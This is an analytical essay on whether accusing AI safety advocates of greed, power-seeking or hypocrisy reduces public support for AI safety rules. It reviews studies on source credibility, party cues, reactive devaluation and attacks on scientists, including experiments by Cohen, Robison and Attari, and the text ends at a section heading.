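# Do attacks on the motives of AI safety advocates reduce public support for AI rules?

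## The claim and the evidence it would need

AI safety rules are legal duties on AI developers that aim to prevent serious harm. They may require a developer to test a model before release, disclose the results, let outsiders review the work or hold back a dangerous model. AI safety advocates, the people who publicly argue for such rules, include researchers, campaigners, officials and some company leaders. Some opponents argue that the rules would cost too much or wouldn't work. Others attack the advocates' motives, accusing them of wanting to shut out competitors, gain power or use fear to sell products. Such accusations recurred throughout the 2026 American dispute over slowing AI.

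A motive attack is a claim that the people behind a proposal act from greed, a wish for power or ill will, whatever the proposal's merits. To settle whether such attacks reduce public support for AI rules, an experiment would need to randomly assign people to see accusations against AI safety advocates and then measure their support for the rules. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The existing evidence comes from experiments on neighbouring subjects, such as climate policy, and from surveys that measure who distrusts whom but not why.

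### From accusation to lost support

For a motive attack to cost a rule support, four things have to happen:

1. A person hears the attack and takes it in.
2. The person believes it.
3. The person trusts the advocate less as a result.
4. The person therefore supports the rule less.

Any of these steps can fail, including the first, because people may not hear the attack. *Does source credibility matter for point-of-decision prompts?* describes signs in a university residence that urged people to take the stairs. Some signs named a leading medical journal and a doctor, others Facebook and a student, and the name made no difference to how well the signs worked. Residents may have assumed that any sign the university allowed was credible, or they may never have noticed whose name was on it. Most people presumably pay about as little attention to who sponsors a technology bill.

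Audiences won't necessarily believe the accusation either, because the accuser has motives too. *Who do we follow online?*, a paper on health messages, sets out the theory that audiences who see an intent to persuade may feel manipulated and resist. The theory applies to an investor who accuses a safety campaigner as much as to the campaigner.

Someone can also believe the accusation without losing trust, because they had none to begin with. A voter who already assumes that every company lobbies in its own interest learns little from hearing that one of them does.

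The weakest step in the claim is the one from lost trust to lost support for rules. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) point out in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* that people cooperate with parties they distrust when outside controls would punish deceit, or when the other party's interests match their own. A legal duty to test AI models is an outside control. Someone who thinks an AI company's chief executive is a liar may still want the tests, or want them more, since distrust of companies can raise demand for rules.

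Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 people see an attack on a rule's sponsor. Sixty take it in, 30 believe it, 20 lose trust in the sponsor and 5 stop supporting the rule. Four times as many people lose trust in the sponsor as stop supporting the rule, so a study that measured only trust would make the attack seem much more damaging to the rule than it was. Much of the research on messengers measures only trust. *How Heuristic Credibility Cues Shape Perceived Credibility on Social Media* pools 18 experiments with 14,188 participants and finds that cues such as who posted a message raise its perceived credibility by about 0.3 standard deviations. (A standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely people's answers spread.) That finding doesn't show whether anyone's view of a policy changed.

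### Self-interest, incompetence and ill will

People often conflate different kinds of accusations against advocates. Mayer and colleagues offer a model of trust that can help distinguish them. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Three perceived qualities support it. Ability means skill in the relevant domain. Benevolence means wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means keeping to principles which that person finds acceptable. The three can vary separately, and a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust. The model concerns two parties in an organisation, such as an employee and a manager, so it can help classify accusations against lobbyists but is not evidence of how voters respond to them.

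An accusation of incompetence is about a person's ability. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives an AI example, in which lawmakers rush to protect the public from a technology they do not understand and turn to the dominant technology companies for expertise. This is not a motive attack, because it presents the lawmakers as well-meaning.

An accusation of self-interest attacks an advocate's benevolence, and also their integrity if the accuser says they are passing off private gain as public concern. In the standard AI version, critics say that a leading company asks the government to license AI developers because it can afford a licence and its smaller rivals cannot. People usually call this regulatory capture, which means that regulation serves the regulated industry, or some firms in it, at the public's expense. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, use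 the term only when a policy outcome is against the public interest and industry influence produced it.

Neither condition mentions a bad motive. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, explains capture with Bruce Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists, in which both groups favour a ban on legal liquor sales, the bootleggers for money and the Baptists out of conviction. Such alliances need not be cynical, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise notes that capture need not be corrupt. Saying that a licence would entrench the big companies is therefore a fair argument about the rule, while saying that they want the licence in order to entrench themselves is an attack on their motives. Real messages tend to contain both, and an experiment that uses such a message cannot separate their effects.

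Talk of regulatory capture is not necessarily an argument for fewer rules. Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions in early 2024, and most of the experts worried that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none at all. Most did not think American AI policy was already captured. Wei and colleagues also doubt that some accusations of capture are sincere, particularly those from corporate figures who stand to benefit from them.

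Ill will, the reverse of benevolence, means that the advocate wants to hurt or dominate people. One example is the claim that campaigners want AI stopped because they despise ordinary people and want to keep them poor. A listener has more reason to distrust a rule if its sponsor means harm than if its sponsor is greedy, since a greedy company can back a good rule that happens to be profitable. But ill will is also much harder to believe of someone, so alleging it may persuade fewer people while doing more damage among those it persuades. An alleged wish for power could count as either greed or ill will, since it covers both ordinary ambition and a plan to rule.

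### Why the messenger matters

Experimental psychologists found long ago that people respond to who is speaking as well as to what is said. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students booklets of four short articles on current topics, keeping the texts the same but varying the name at the end. Some booklets attributed an article on whether atomic submarines were feasible to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others attributed it to *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. Before the experiment, about 94% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, and about 1% had rated *Pravda* trustworthy.

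When the article carried a trusted name, opinion moved towards its position in a net 23.0% of cases, compared with 6.6% when it carried a distrusted name. The students learned the facts about equally well in both conditions, getting 84.0% of quiz questions right in one and 81.5% in the other, so they knew what the distrusted source had said but less often accepted it.

The main analysis rests on only 61 students, and the results varied by article. The gap between trusted and distrusted sources was 36 points for the submarine article, but on the future of cinemas a distrusted gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune* magazine. Hovland and Weiss also had no group that read the articles with a neutral source, so, as they acknowledge, the gap could come from trusted names helping, distrusted names hurting, or both. The claim about motive attacks needs evidence that distrust hurts. The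 students also already distrusted *Pravda*, whereas a motive attack has to create that distrust.

One explanation for why the source of a message matters is that people who know little about a subject use it as a shortcut. A source cue, which is information about who is speaking or who backs a policy, takes far less effort to use than reading a bill. Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010) pooled 53 sets of data covering 4,502 people in *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes*. On average, a credible source was more persuasive than a non-credible one by 0.35 standard deviations. The advantage was 0.75 among people who had neither an existing attitude nor much knowledge, and 0.33 among people who knew equally little but already had an attitude. This is roughly what the shortcut explanation predicts.

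It is not obvious which of those numbers should apply to AI rules, because many people have some feeling about AI but no view on a particular bill. Kumkale and colleagues also included only experiments that succeeded in making participants see one source as less credible. Their averages therefore describe what happens once a source has been discredited. The average effect of trying to discredit a source must be smaller, depending on how often the attempt fails.

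The other account gives the public more credit, because it treats the sponsor's motive as evidence about the rule. Voters cannot check the thresholds, exemptions and enforcement that determine a bill's effects, but they can ask who wants the bill and why, and infer from that what it will do. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed Californian voters who faced five complicated ballot measures on insurance reform. Voters who knew little about the measures but knew the insurance industry's position voted much as better-informed voters did. They may have been using a crude rule of thumb or reasoning soundly about what insurers would pay for, and the survey does not show which.

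The accounts lead to different predictions. If people use the sponsor as a shortcut for judging the rule, a plain summary of the rule should weaken the effect of an attack on the sponsor. If they are inferring hidden effects of the rule, a summary should help only as far as they believe it is complete, and the content of the accusation should also matter. For example, an accusation of greed should reduce support for a rule that would plausibly enrich its sponsor, but have little effect on support for a rule that would cost the sponsor money.

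*Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion* describes how a source's traits can colour the way people process arguments even when they think hard about them. The Yale students showed a similar effect. Those who already agreed with an article judged its conclusion justified by the facts 71.7% of the time when it carried a trusted name and 51.2% of the time when it carried an untrusted one, though the facts were the same.

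Source effects can also fade. When Hovland and Weiss tested the students again four weeks later, agreement had fallen among those given a trusted source and risen among those given a distrusted one. The net changes in opinion were now about 12% and 14% respectively, so the original gap had disappeared. Hovland and Weiss proposed that people remember the content but stop connecting it with the speaker. Psychologists call the delayed rise in agreement with a distrusted source the sleeper effect, and have long disputed it. Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, ran seven replications with 656 people and found no such rise, although the trusted source's advantage shrank when people were unprepared to argue back. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, called the effect notoriously hard to reproduce and found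 it mostly when the reason for doubt came after the message rather than before it.

Kumkale and Albarracín pooled this literature in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (2004). Over time, agreement with discredited messages rose by 0.08 standard deviations, while agreement with credible ones fell by 0.21. The gap therefore narrows mostly because agreement with credible messages falls. It usually does not close completely. In the 2010 analysis, credible sources still had an average advantage of 0.21 after about two weeks.

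This suggests that the effect of a single attack on advocates' motives may wear off if people hear it after the case for a rule. In a 1953 experiment that Kumkale and colleagues include, the gap between sources had vanished after three weeks among people who weren't reminded who had spoken. Among people who were reminded, the gap was 0.75 standard deviations, larger than at the start. Opponents rarely make a political accusation only once, and repeating it would give people this kind of reminder.

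### Telling cause from correlation

If a survey found that people who distrust AI safety advocates also oppose AI safety rules, that would not show that the distrust caused the opposition, or that attacks on the advocates' motives caused either. Someone who already dislikes regulation may adopt the accusation afterwards because it fits their view. A general suspicion of authority could also produce both attitudes in someone who never heard the accusation.

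Researchers have met this problem before. An American wartime study found that soldiers who took an Army film for propaganda changed their opinions less than soldiers who took it for information. Hovland and Weiss objected that suspicious people may be harder to persuade anyway, and they designed their own experiment to avoid this problem. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in risk regulation*, raised the same difficulty about genetically modified food in Britain. People who trust regulators tend to accept a technology more, but they may trust the regulators because they already accept the technology.

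Random assignment deals with this problem. In a survey experiment, researchers use chance to decide which message each participant gets, then compare the groups' answers. Chance spreads the suspicious, the partisan and the well-informed evenly across the groups, so a difference larger than luck would explain, called the treatment effect, must come from the message. *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* (2025) randomly assigned 1,000 people sceptical about climate change to read either one of 60 newspaper articles on the subject or a control article. Among the 935 whose answers were usable, belief that the problem is urgent rose by 0.230 standard deviations. An index that also counted policy support, personal action and a donation rose by only 0.072, as most of these other measures hardly changed.

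A good test of motive attacks would separately measure belief in the accusation, trust in the advocate and support for the rule. It would also need a comparison group that hears criticism of the rule but no accusation, so that the effect of the accusation can be separated from the effect of the criticism. Even then, it would measure the effect of only one exposure, without the repetition and rebuttals of a real campaign.

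It would also have to be large. Suppose 80% of people support a rule and an attack cuts that to 75%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none (a 5% significance level). The number of people needed in each group is then approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two levels of support, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power. With 0.80 and 0.75 the answer is about 1,090 people per group. For a fall from 80% to 78% it is about 6,500, because the size of the difference enters as a square.

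A small experiment can miss a real effect or exaggerate it. With 500 people per group, it would miss a true five-point fall in support slightly more than half the time, so a null result would be weak evidence that the attack has no effect. A fall must also reach about five points to be statistically significant at that size, so if the true fall were two points, any experiment that detected it would overstate it by more than double. Larger groups are needed if only some people believe the attack. If it lowers support by five points when everyone believes it, but only half of the audience does, the average fall is 2.5 points and the experiment needs about 4,200 people per group.

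## The same proposal from a distrusted sponsor

Psychologists and political scientists have long run a simpler experiment than the ideal one. They show everyone the same proposal and change only the name of its supposed sponsor. If people like the proposal less under a distrusted name, then distrust of a sponsor can reduce support for a policy, which is the weakest step in the claim about motive attacks.

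### Peace plans from the other side

Reactive devaluation means rating a proposal lower because an adversary supposedly made it. The psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger wrote about it in 1991, and *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) treats it as one of the barriers to ending a conflict. It can be rational, because an adversary's support for a plan is some evidence of what the plan would do.

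Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, tested the idea with real documents from an ongoing conflict. In the first study, Israeli Jews rated an Israeli peace plan less favourably when they thought the Palestinians had written it than when they thought their own government had. The second study used a Palestinian plan, and both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs rated it lower when the researchers attributed it to the other side.

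The second study also split the Jewish participants into hawks and doves. The Israeli government of the time was dovish, and hawks, unlike doves, thought a proposal under its name was relatively bad for Israeli Jews and good for their adversaries. So people can distrust even their own elected government as a sponsor if they doubt whose interests it serves. This is closer to the dispute over AI rules, where the advocates and doubters are mostly fellow citizens.

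In a later set of experiments, *Affirming The Self To Promote Agreement With Another* (Ward, Atkins and colleagues, 2011) had participants judge a concession from a professor. They tended to think less of a concession once he had offered it than of one he had not offered. This tendency shrank if they had first thought about a personal value that mattered to them. That exercise gave them no new information about the concession or the professor, and Ward and colleagues concluded that it affected people's motives rather than their reasoning. If so, people devalue these offers partly because they are reluctant to accept things from an opponent, and explaining the proposal better would not remove that reluctance.

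### Welfare policies and political parties

The best-known experiments of this kind concern American parties. Cohen (2003), in *Party Over Policy*, gave students a made-up newspaper report about a state welfare proposal. The generous version offered almost $800 a month for a family with one child, full medical insurance, $2,000 in food stamps and two years of college tuition. The harsh version paid $250 a month, ended permanently after 18 months and offered hardly anything else. Both were more extreme than any real American programme. Half the students read that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the policy, and the other half read the reverse.

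The first study began with 48 liberals and 31 conservatives, and Cohen dropped seven of them before the analysis. On a seven-point scale, liberals rated the policy 5.46 on average if Democrats backed it and 3.15 if Republicans did. Conservatives rated it 5.49 with Republican backing and 2.69 without. The standard deviation within each condition was typically about one point, so these gaps are well over two standard deviations, which is very large for persuasion research. Whether the policy was generous or harsh had no detectable effect on which camp liked it.

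These figures compare one's own party with the rival party, so they don't show whether the trusted name helped or the distrusted name hurt. The second study, with 54 liberals, added groups that heard nothing about the parties. Without party labels, the liberals preferred the generous policy, 4.75 to 3.31. The harsh policy rose to 5.00 when Democrats supported it, and the generous policy fell to 3.20 when Republicans supported it. A distrusted sponsor can therefore hurt a policy that people would otherwise like, and here the damage was about as large as the benefit from a trusted sponsor.

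However, the students who read that Republicans backed the generous policy also read that their own party opposed it, which could explain some or all of the fall in support. Hearing that AI safety campaigners are greedy doesn't tell people where their own party stands, so Cohen's design probably exaggerates the effect of distrusting a sponsor. The reports also quoted politicians arguing for each side. When Cohen removed the quotations in a follow-up with 29 liberals, and told some of them only that Democrats opposed the generous policy, support fell from 5.20 to 4.07.

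Cohen ran a third study to test whether the students had read the party label and skipped the rest. In it, 31 conservatives saw the two policies side by side. Those who got party labels remembered as many details as those who did not, and reported reading just as closely, but their preference still switched to whichever policy Republicans supported.

In a fourth study, 49 liberals read about a job training programme, and some of them also read that Democrats opposed it. Among those told nothing about the parties, 76% chose to write an editorial in favour of the programme, while 71% of those told about the opposition wrote one against it. The second group was also more likely to describe the programme in terms of things like menial work and low pay, and less likely to mention good training. These more negative thoughts accounted for almost half of the effect of the Democrats' opposition on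 attitudes. This fits the idea that people treat the sponsor as evidence about what a policy will do, although they could also have been finding reasons for a view they had already taken from their party.

The students did not think they had been influenced in this way. In the first study, they rated the influence of the proposal's details on their view at 5.71 out of 7, and the influence of what a typical Democrat or Republican believes at 3.25. Polls that ask people whether a bill's backers matter to them are therefore a poor measure of how much the backers affect their views.

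Cohen found, surprisingly, that each party was more persuasive when it backed the policy people would not expect from it. Under Republican sponsorship, the generous policy scored 4.94 and the harsh one 3.70. Under Democratic sponsorship, the harsh policy did slightly better than the generous one. One explanation Cohen offers is that people trust a speaker who argues against their own apparent interest. An AI company that asks for rules on itself should have the same advantage. Accusing the company of secretly wanting the rules in order to shut out smaller rivals removes that advantage, because the request no longer seems to go against its interest.

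These results may not apply well to ordinary voters, because Cohen picked students with strong party loyalties and strong feelings about welfare. Depending on the term, only 4% to 17% of the students surveyed qualified as conservatives and 7% to 38% as liberals. But parties do influence voters outside the laboratory. In *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, Nemčok, Wass and Vesa used two welfare reforms in Finland as a natural experiment and found that voters' preferences shifted in response to reforms their own parties had started.

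### One pension law under two presidents

Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017), in *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, studied a wider range of people and tested their views on nudges, a type of policy associated with neither party. Nudges steer people's behaviour without forbidding anything or changing financial incentives much. A common example is automatically enrolling employees in a pension plan while letting them opt out.

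In the experiment closest to the question here, 355 American adults read about automatic enrolment and about a law that encouraged it. Some read that the Bush administration had enforced the law and others that the Obama administration had. Both statements were true. Participants then rated how much they supported automatic enrolment as a general policy tool, and how ethical, coercive or manipulative they thought it was.

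Very liberal participants favoured the proposal more when its sponsor was Obama, by an estimated 0.51 standard deviations, and very conservative participants favoured it more when its sponsor was Bush, by an estimated 0.60. Moderates showed much less bias. The estimates for the two extremes come from a line fitted to all participants' answers, and the overall pattern was only just statistically significant (p = 0.05).

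The other three experiments kept the nudge the same and changed the example that illustrated it. For instance, some people read about a nudge to get poor families to take up food assistance, while others read about using it to get rich people to claim tax breaks. The researchers told participants to set the example aside and judge the method. Among 462 adults, the example still shifted very liberal people's judgments by 0.62 standard deviations and very conservative people's by 0.26 in the opposite direction. The estimated bias was larger among 107 senior state and local officials, at 0.73 and 0.85. A study of 48 mayors found a bias in the same direction but was too small to be conclusive.

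When Tannenbaum and colleagues removed the sponsors and the examples, liberals and conservatives rated the nudges similarly. People who seemed to object to nudging on ethical grounds were often objecting to Bush or Obama. Some objections to AI rules that sound principled may likewise be objections to the people asking for the rules.

But putting Obama's name on the law raised support among liberals and lowered it among conservatives, so average support would hardly change in an evenly divided country. An experiment can therefore find a strong sponsor effect in each camp without showing that the sponsor reduces overall support. A motive attack is different because it gives everyone who believes it a reason to support the rules less. It would lower average support unless the advocates' admirers responded by backing the rules more strongly.

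### When people know what the policy does

Cohen's students seemed to ignore the content of a policy once they knew who backed it. In larger experiments, content has mattered more. In a 2009 study by the political scientist Adam Berinsky, 4,019 American adults considered a military intervention in South Korea. Support was between 12% and 22% higher when both parties were united behind the intervention than when both were united against it, depending on what else people read. Changing the reasons for the intervention and the likely casualties had a smaller effect, between 5% and 12%, but participants got only one to three sentences about them.

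Knowing the details of a policy can also make people less likely to follow their party. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) summarises two large experiments with American adults by the psychologist Ryan McKay and a colleague. They gave some participants factual details of a policy and put others in conditions that demanded more mental effort. The details made people rely less on party cues, by an amount that varied with the issue, while the extra effort made no measurable difference. This fits the idea that people use the sponsor as a shortcut when they know little about the policy. It is harder to reconcile with Cohen's study, in which students had plenty of details and followed their party anyway. That may be because those students were committed partisans judging one of the most partisan issues in American politics.

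### Saying that the sponsor was bought

All of these experiments change a name. *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* (Robison, 2021) also adds an attack on the sponsor's motives. The participants were Americans who identified with or leaned towards a party. One group read about a policy with no mention of the parties. A second group read that their own party supported it and the other party opposed it. A third group read the same information, plus a paragraph implying that lobbyists and donors had bought their party's position. In most versions of that paragraph, watchdog groups pointed out that those who would benefit from the change had given large sums to the party's legislators while they were writing it, and an analyst called the donations a "huge down payment".

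The first experiment, with 1,013 people, was about moving air traffic control to a private non-profit body. The second and third, with 1,582 and 2,460 people, were about state taxes. Across the three, hearing that one's own party supported the policy raised support by about 8 points on a 100-point scale. Adding the accusation cut that rise roughly in half, to about 4 points, so the policy was still more popular than it was with no party attached.

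The third experiment varied who had done the lobbying. Labour union influence lowered support by 5 points among Democrats, and company influence lowered it by 12 points among Republicans, even though each party might be expected to tolerate pressure from that group.

The accusation did not work mainly by changing what people thought the policy would do. Participants who knew that their party backed the tax change expected better economic results from it, and those who had also read the accusation expected results almost as good. Robison explains this with a theory that people are "wary cooperators", who go along with a group but hate being taken advantage of, so they will reject even a decision they like if the person making it seems to be serving himself. The previous section gave two other accounts, in which people use the sponsor as a shortcut or as evidence about the rule. If Robison's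 account is right, showing that an AI rule would work may not fully answer the charge that its backers are profiteers. But the evidence for it is mixed. In a further analysis, Republicans did expect less of the policy after reading the accusation, and only Democrats withdrew support without lowering their expectations.

Robison ran the tax experiment again in September 2020, with 1,027 people, and the result did not replicate. The party's backing raised support by 12 points without the accusation and by 10 points with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Robison suggests that a presidential campaign had made people keen to defend their side, and that they had already heard a lot about taxes. Those explanations are plausible, but Robison proposed them after seeing the result. With all four experiments pooled, the accusation still cut the effect of the party's backing by about half.

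The 2020 experiment also included a group that read the accusation without learning which party was behind the policy. This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing an attack on AI safety advocates, because the participants had no loyalty to the people accused. Their rating of the legislators' motives fell by 7 points. Support for the policy fell by 3 points, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 1, so the effect on support could be politically serious or zero. The experiment provides clearer evidence that the attack damaged the sponsors' reputation than that it reduced support for the policy.

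### From rival parties to accused AI advocates

These studies differ from an attack on AI safety advocates in several ways, some of which would strengthen the effect and others weaken it.

A Democrat who reads that Republicans support a bill can draw on years of disagreement over taxes, welfare and much else. An accusation gives the audience only a single assertion, which they can disbelieve. In this respect, party-cue experiments overstate the effect a motive attack would have. Robison also overstates it, to a lesser extent, because the accusers in that study were watchdog groups and an analyst with no stake in the policy, who are more credible than a venture capitalist accusing a safety campaigner of greed.

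On the other hand, naming a rival as a proposal's sponsor doesn't accuse him of malice. Most Democrats presumably think a Republican senator is wrong about welfare without thinking he wants to hurt poor people. None of these experiments tests an accusation of ill will, which might reduce support more than a party label does among people who believe the accusation.

Party loyalties are also much stronger than most people's feelings about AI safety advocates, whom many voters could not name. This mostly makes the effect smaller for advocates. Cohen's students had a party to side with. Robison's participants had a trusted sponsor whose endorsement raised support by 8 points, and the accusation could remove half of that gain. An unknown campaigner's endorsement may not raise support at all, so an accusation would have no gain to remove. The political independents in Robison's third experiment,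 who had no party to follow, responded to neither the endorsements nor the accusations, though there were few of them. Scientists may be a better comparison than parties, because people also know them mostly by their role.

Weak loyalties could make an attack more effective in another way. People defend their own party, which Robison thinks may be why the accusation did so little in 2020. Few people feel the same loyalty to the head of an AI company. People with no opinion of the advocates also have no reason to doubt the first thing they hear about them.

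Much of the research on reactive devaluation and political parties also compares a distrusted sponsor with a trusted one. That should usually produce a bigger gap than comparing the same sponsor with and without an accusation. In Cohen's first study, replacing one party's label with the other's moved a policy's rating by well over 2 points, compared with about 1.6 points in the second study, where a party label was added to a policy that had none.

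Robison's experiments are a better basis than Cohen's for guessing about AI rules, because only Robison's included an accusation and they used far more people. They suggest that support falls by a few points on a 100-point scale among people who have just read the attack, and there is a real chance that the drop is close to zero. Cohen's much larger effects show what can happen when committed partisans use a sponsor's name to tell which side they are on. An attack on AI safety advocates could come to work the same way if one party adopted AI rules as its cause and the other used the accusation to argue against the rules.

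## Accusing scientists of corruption or hypocrisy

Many advocates of AI safety rules are scientists. Psychologists have tested several kinds of attack on scientists, mostly in medicine and climate research. Some experiments measure trust in the scientist, while others measure belief in a claim, such as that a chemical prevents cancer, or support for a policy.

An AI researcher might warn that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and ask for a law requiring companies to test for this. If a voter learns that the researcher owns shares in a testing company, he may stop trusting her but still believe the warning because he has heard it from other people. Another voter may trust her and believe the warning, but oppose the law because he thinks it is too expensive.

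### Six attacks on a researcher

*The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) compared attacks on researchers with an attack on the research itself. Participants read 12 scientific claims, mixed with 12 others to hide the study's purpose. The claims were invented or obscure so that nobody would have a settled opinion about them. Six of the 12 appeared alone, and the other six each came with a different kind of one-sentence criticism.

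One claim, attributed to a Dr Martinez, was that a chemical in a brand of foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. The table lists the six criticisms of him and how much each kind lowered belief across all the claims, in points on a six-point scale.

| Kind of attack | What people read about Dr Martinez | Fall among 439 students | Fall among 199 adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed research | His study had no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
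| Faked data in this research | An ethics committee found that he fabricated some of the data | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Faked data in the past | An ethics committee found that he fabricated data in an earlier paper | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Conflict of interest | He has been a paid consultant to the powder's maker for over eight years | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Poor training | His degree is from a university with very low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
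| Sloppiness | Many researchers in his field feel that he is sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Participants were told to judge whether the claim was true and ignore what they thought of the researcher or his methods. Even so, a conflict of interest lowered belief by 0.41 standard deviations among the students and 0.58 among the adults. The flaw in the research and the two kinds of fabrication had similar effects, and the differences among all four could be due to chance. Neither attack on the researcher's competence had a statistically significant effect.

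Barnes and colleagues had expected the flaw in the research to do more damage than a conflict of interest, because a missing control group is always relevant to whether a finding is true. They had also expected an accusation of faking the data behind the finding, which discredits both the man and the research, to do more damage than the flaw alone, but it did not. They suggest that one serious criticism may remove most of people's trust, leaving little for another to remove.

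They also suggest that attacks on a person's benevolence and integrity, in Mayer and colleagues' terms, work better than attacks on ability. If so, opponents of AI rules would do better to call safety researchers corrupt than incompetent. But the accusations also came with different amounts of evidence. An official committee had found the fabrication, and the questionnaire stated the consultancy as fact, whereas the sloppiness was only other researchers' opinion. Perhaps a committee's finding that Dr Martinez was incompetent would have worked just as well.

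The conflict-of-interest sentence is also milder than a typical motive attack. It gives a fact that anyone could check and leaves readers to draw the conclusion, without accusing Dr Martinez of lying for money. Nobody in the experiment disputed it, so Barnes and colleagues measured the effect of an accusation that people accept. They also chose claims about which people had no existing attitude, and Kumkale and colleagues found that a source's credibility matters most in such cases. The effect on belief in AI risks would probably be smaller.

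The adult experiment repeated the student one with the same materials and got much the same result. Barnes still told PsyPost (2018) that people should wait for a replication before relying on the finding. The experiments also measured only belief in claims, not views on policy. Such beliefs may affect behaviour, since a similar measure matched participants' choice of prescription drug in an earlier experiment by the same group. But that choice depends almost entirely on beliefs about the drug, whereas people have many other reasons to support or oppose a law.

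### Climate researchers with large carbon footprints

Accusing someone of hypocrisy means claiming that they don't follow their own advice. This mainly attacks their integrity, and it is an obvious accusation to make against the head of an AI company who calls AI dangerous while building it. Climate researchers often face it because many of them fly a lot.

*Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2016) reports two large online surveys. Each participant read one of 18 randomly assigned descriptions of a climate researcher who advises people to fly less, save energy at home and use public transport. On a scale from −1 to +1, participants rated the researcher's credibility at 0.55 on average if he used little energy at home and 0.00 if he used a lot. People who found him less credible were also less inclined to save energy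 themselves.

Participants cared more about the researcher's energy use at home than about his flights, although flying is a much bigger part of a researcher's footprint, as Attari points out in Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect*. Many participants may have excused the flights as part of the job. If so, they were judging the researcher's character more than the harm he did.

*Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (Attari and colleagues, 2019) measured support for public policy, which the 2016 surveys did not ask about, so its experiment is one of the closest to the question of AI rules. The 3,646 American adults recruited online each read about a talk by a leading climate researcher who recommended one of six policies: regulating carbon dioxide, taxing it, building nuclear power plants, stabilising the population, promoting renewable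 energy or investing in public transport. An audience member then asked the researcher how much energy he used at home. In one version he had a modest house, a low bill and a green supplier, and in the other he had a large house and a high bill and had done nothing about either.

The researcher's average credibility was 0.51 in the first version and 0.07 in the second. Support for his policy, on a five-point scale, was about 0.2 points lower if he used a lot of energy, except for renewable energy, the most popular of the six policies, where the gap was 0.07 points and could easily be due to chance. The drop in credibility was 22% of its scale's full range, and the drop in policy support was about 5%.

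Some of the fall in credibility followed almost automatically from how it was measured. One of the six questions that made up the score was whether the researcher's behaviour was consistent with his advice, and it plainly isn't if he tells people to save energy but wastes it himself. A participant who switched from "agree" to "disagree" on that question alone would lower the score by about 0.17.

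Attari and colleagues conclude that climate advocates are highly vulnerable to personal attacks. That seems right about their reputations, but policy support fell by a modest 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and even this may overstate the harm. Participants learned about the researcher's home in every version of the experiment, so some of the gap may come from the modest house raising support rather than the high energy bill lowering it. The researcher also admitted to the high bill himself, so participants had no reason to doubt it. Still, it is notable that the bill affected support at all, since it has no bearing on whether a carbon tax would work. Participants may have thought that he would have changed suppliers if he really believed his own warnings.

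In the same data, trust in the researcher was strongly correlated with support for the carbon tax. Among people who gave him a credibility score below −0.5, 26 out of 34 opposed the tax, while among those who scored him above 0.75, 69 out of 81 supported it. This correlation could greatly overstate the effect of credibility, because people who already like a tax may also think well of whoever proposes it.

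Attari and colleagues varied the researcher's energy use at random, which allows a rough check of how much of the link between credibility and support is causal. In their statistical model, each extra point of credibility goes with 0.94 points more support for nuclear power and 0.51 points more for public transport. If credibility caused all of that, the 0.44-point fall in credibility should have cut support by about 0.41 points for nuclear power and 0.22 for public transport. Support actually fell by about 0.2 points for both. The link for public transport could be entirely causal, but about half of the link for nuclear power seems to have another source. One likely source is that people who dislike nuclear power think less of a researcher who recommends it. The researcher scored 0.07 points lower on credibility when he advocated nuclear power, regardless of his energy use.

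### Whether changing one's ways helps

In another experiment in the 2019 paper, Attari and colleagues tested whether a researcher could recover from a charge of hypocrisy. They told 1,772 people about a researcher who flew all over the world or used far more energy at home than average. Some read that he still did so, some that he had cut down, and some that he had changed completely, for instance by giving up flying or moving to a smaller house with solar panels.

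Participants found a researcher who had cut their footprint even partly about as credible as one with a low footprint, and participants' intentions to save energy recovered too. The experiment did not measure support for policies, so it doesn't show whether reform would also win back support for a carbon tax. Participants also learned about the bad behaviour and the reform at the same time, and someone who has thought of a public figure as a hypocrite for months may be harder to persuade.

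Experts' behaviour seems to matter more than ordinary people's. *Credibility, communication, and climate change* (Sparkman and Attari, 2020) compared experts and neighbours who promoted green behaviour. According to Attari's summary, *New work*, failing to follow their own advice hurt both, but experts much more. Highly virtuous advocates did no better than fairly virtuous ones, and if anything slightly worse.

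An AI campaigner accused of profiting from fear could similarly sell any shares she owns in companies that would benefit. The head of an AI company has a harder problem, because the equivalent of giving up flying would be to stop building the technology. No change in behaviour can disprove a claim about secret motives, since an accuser can always describe the change as part of the plan.

### Scientists who campaign

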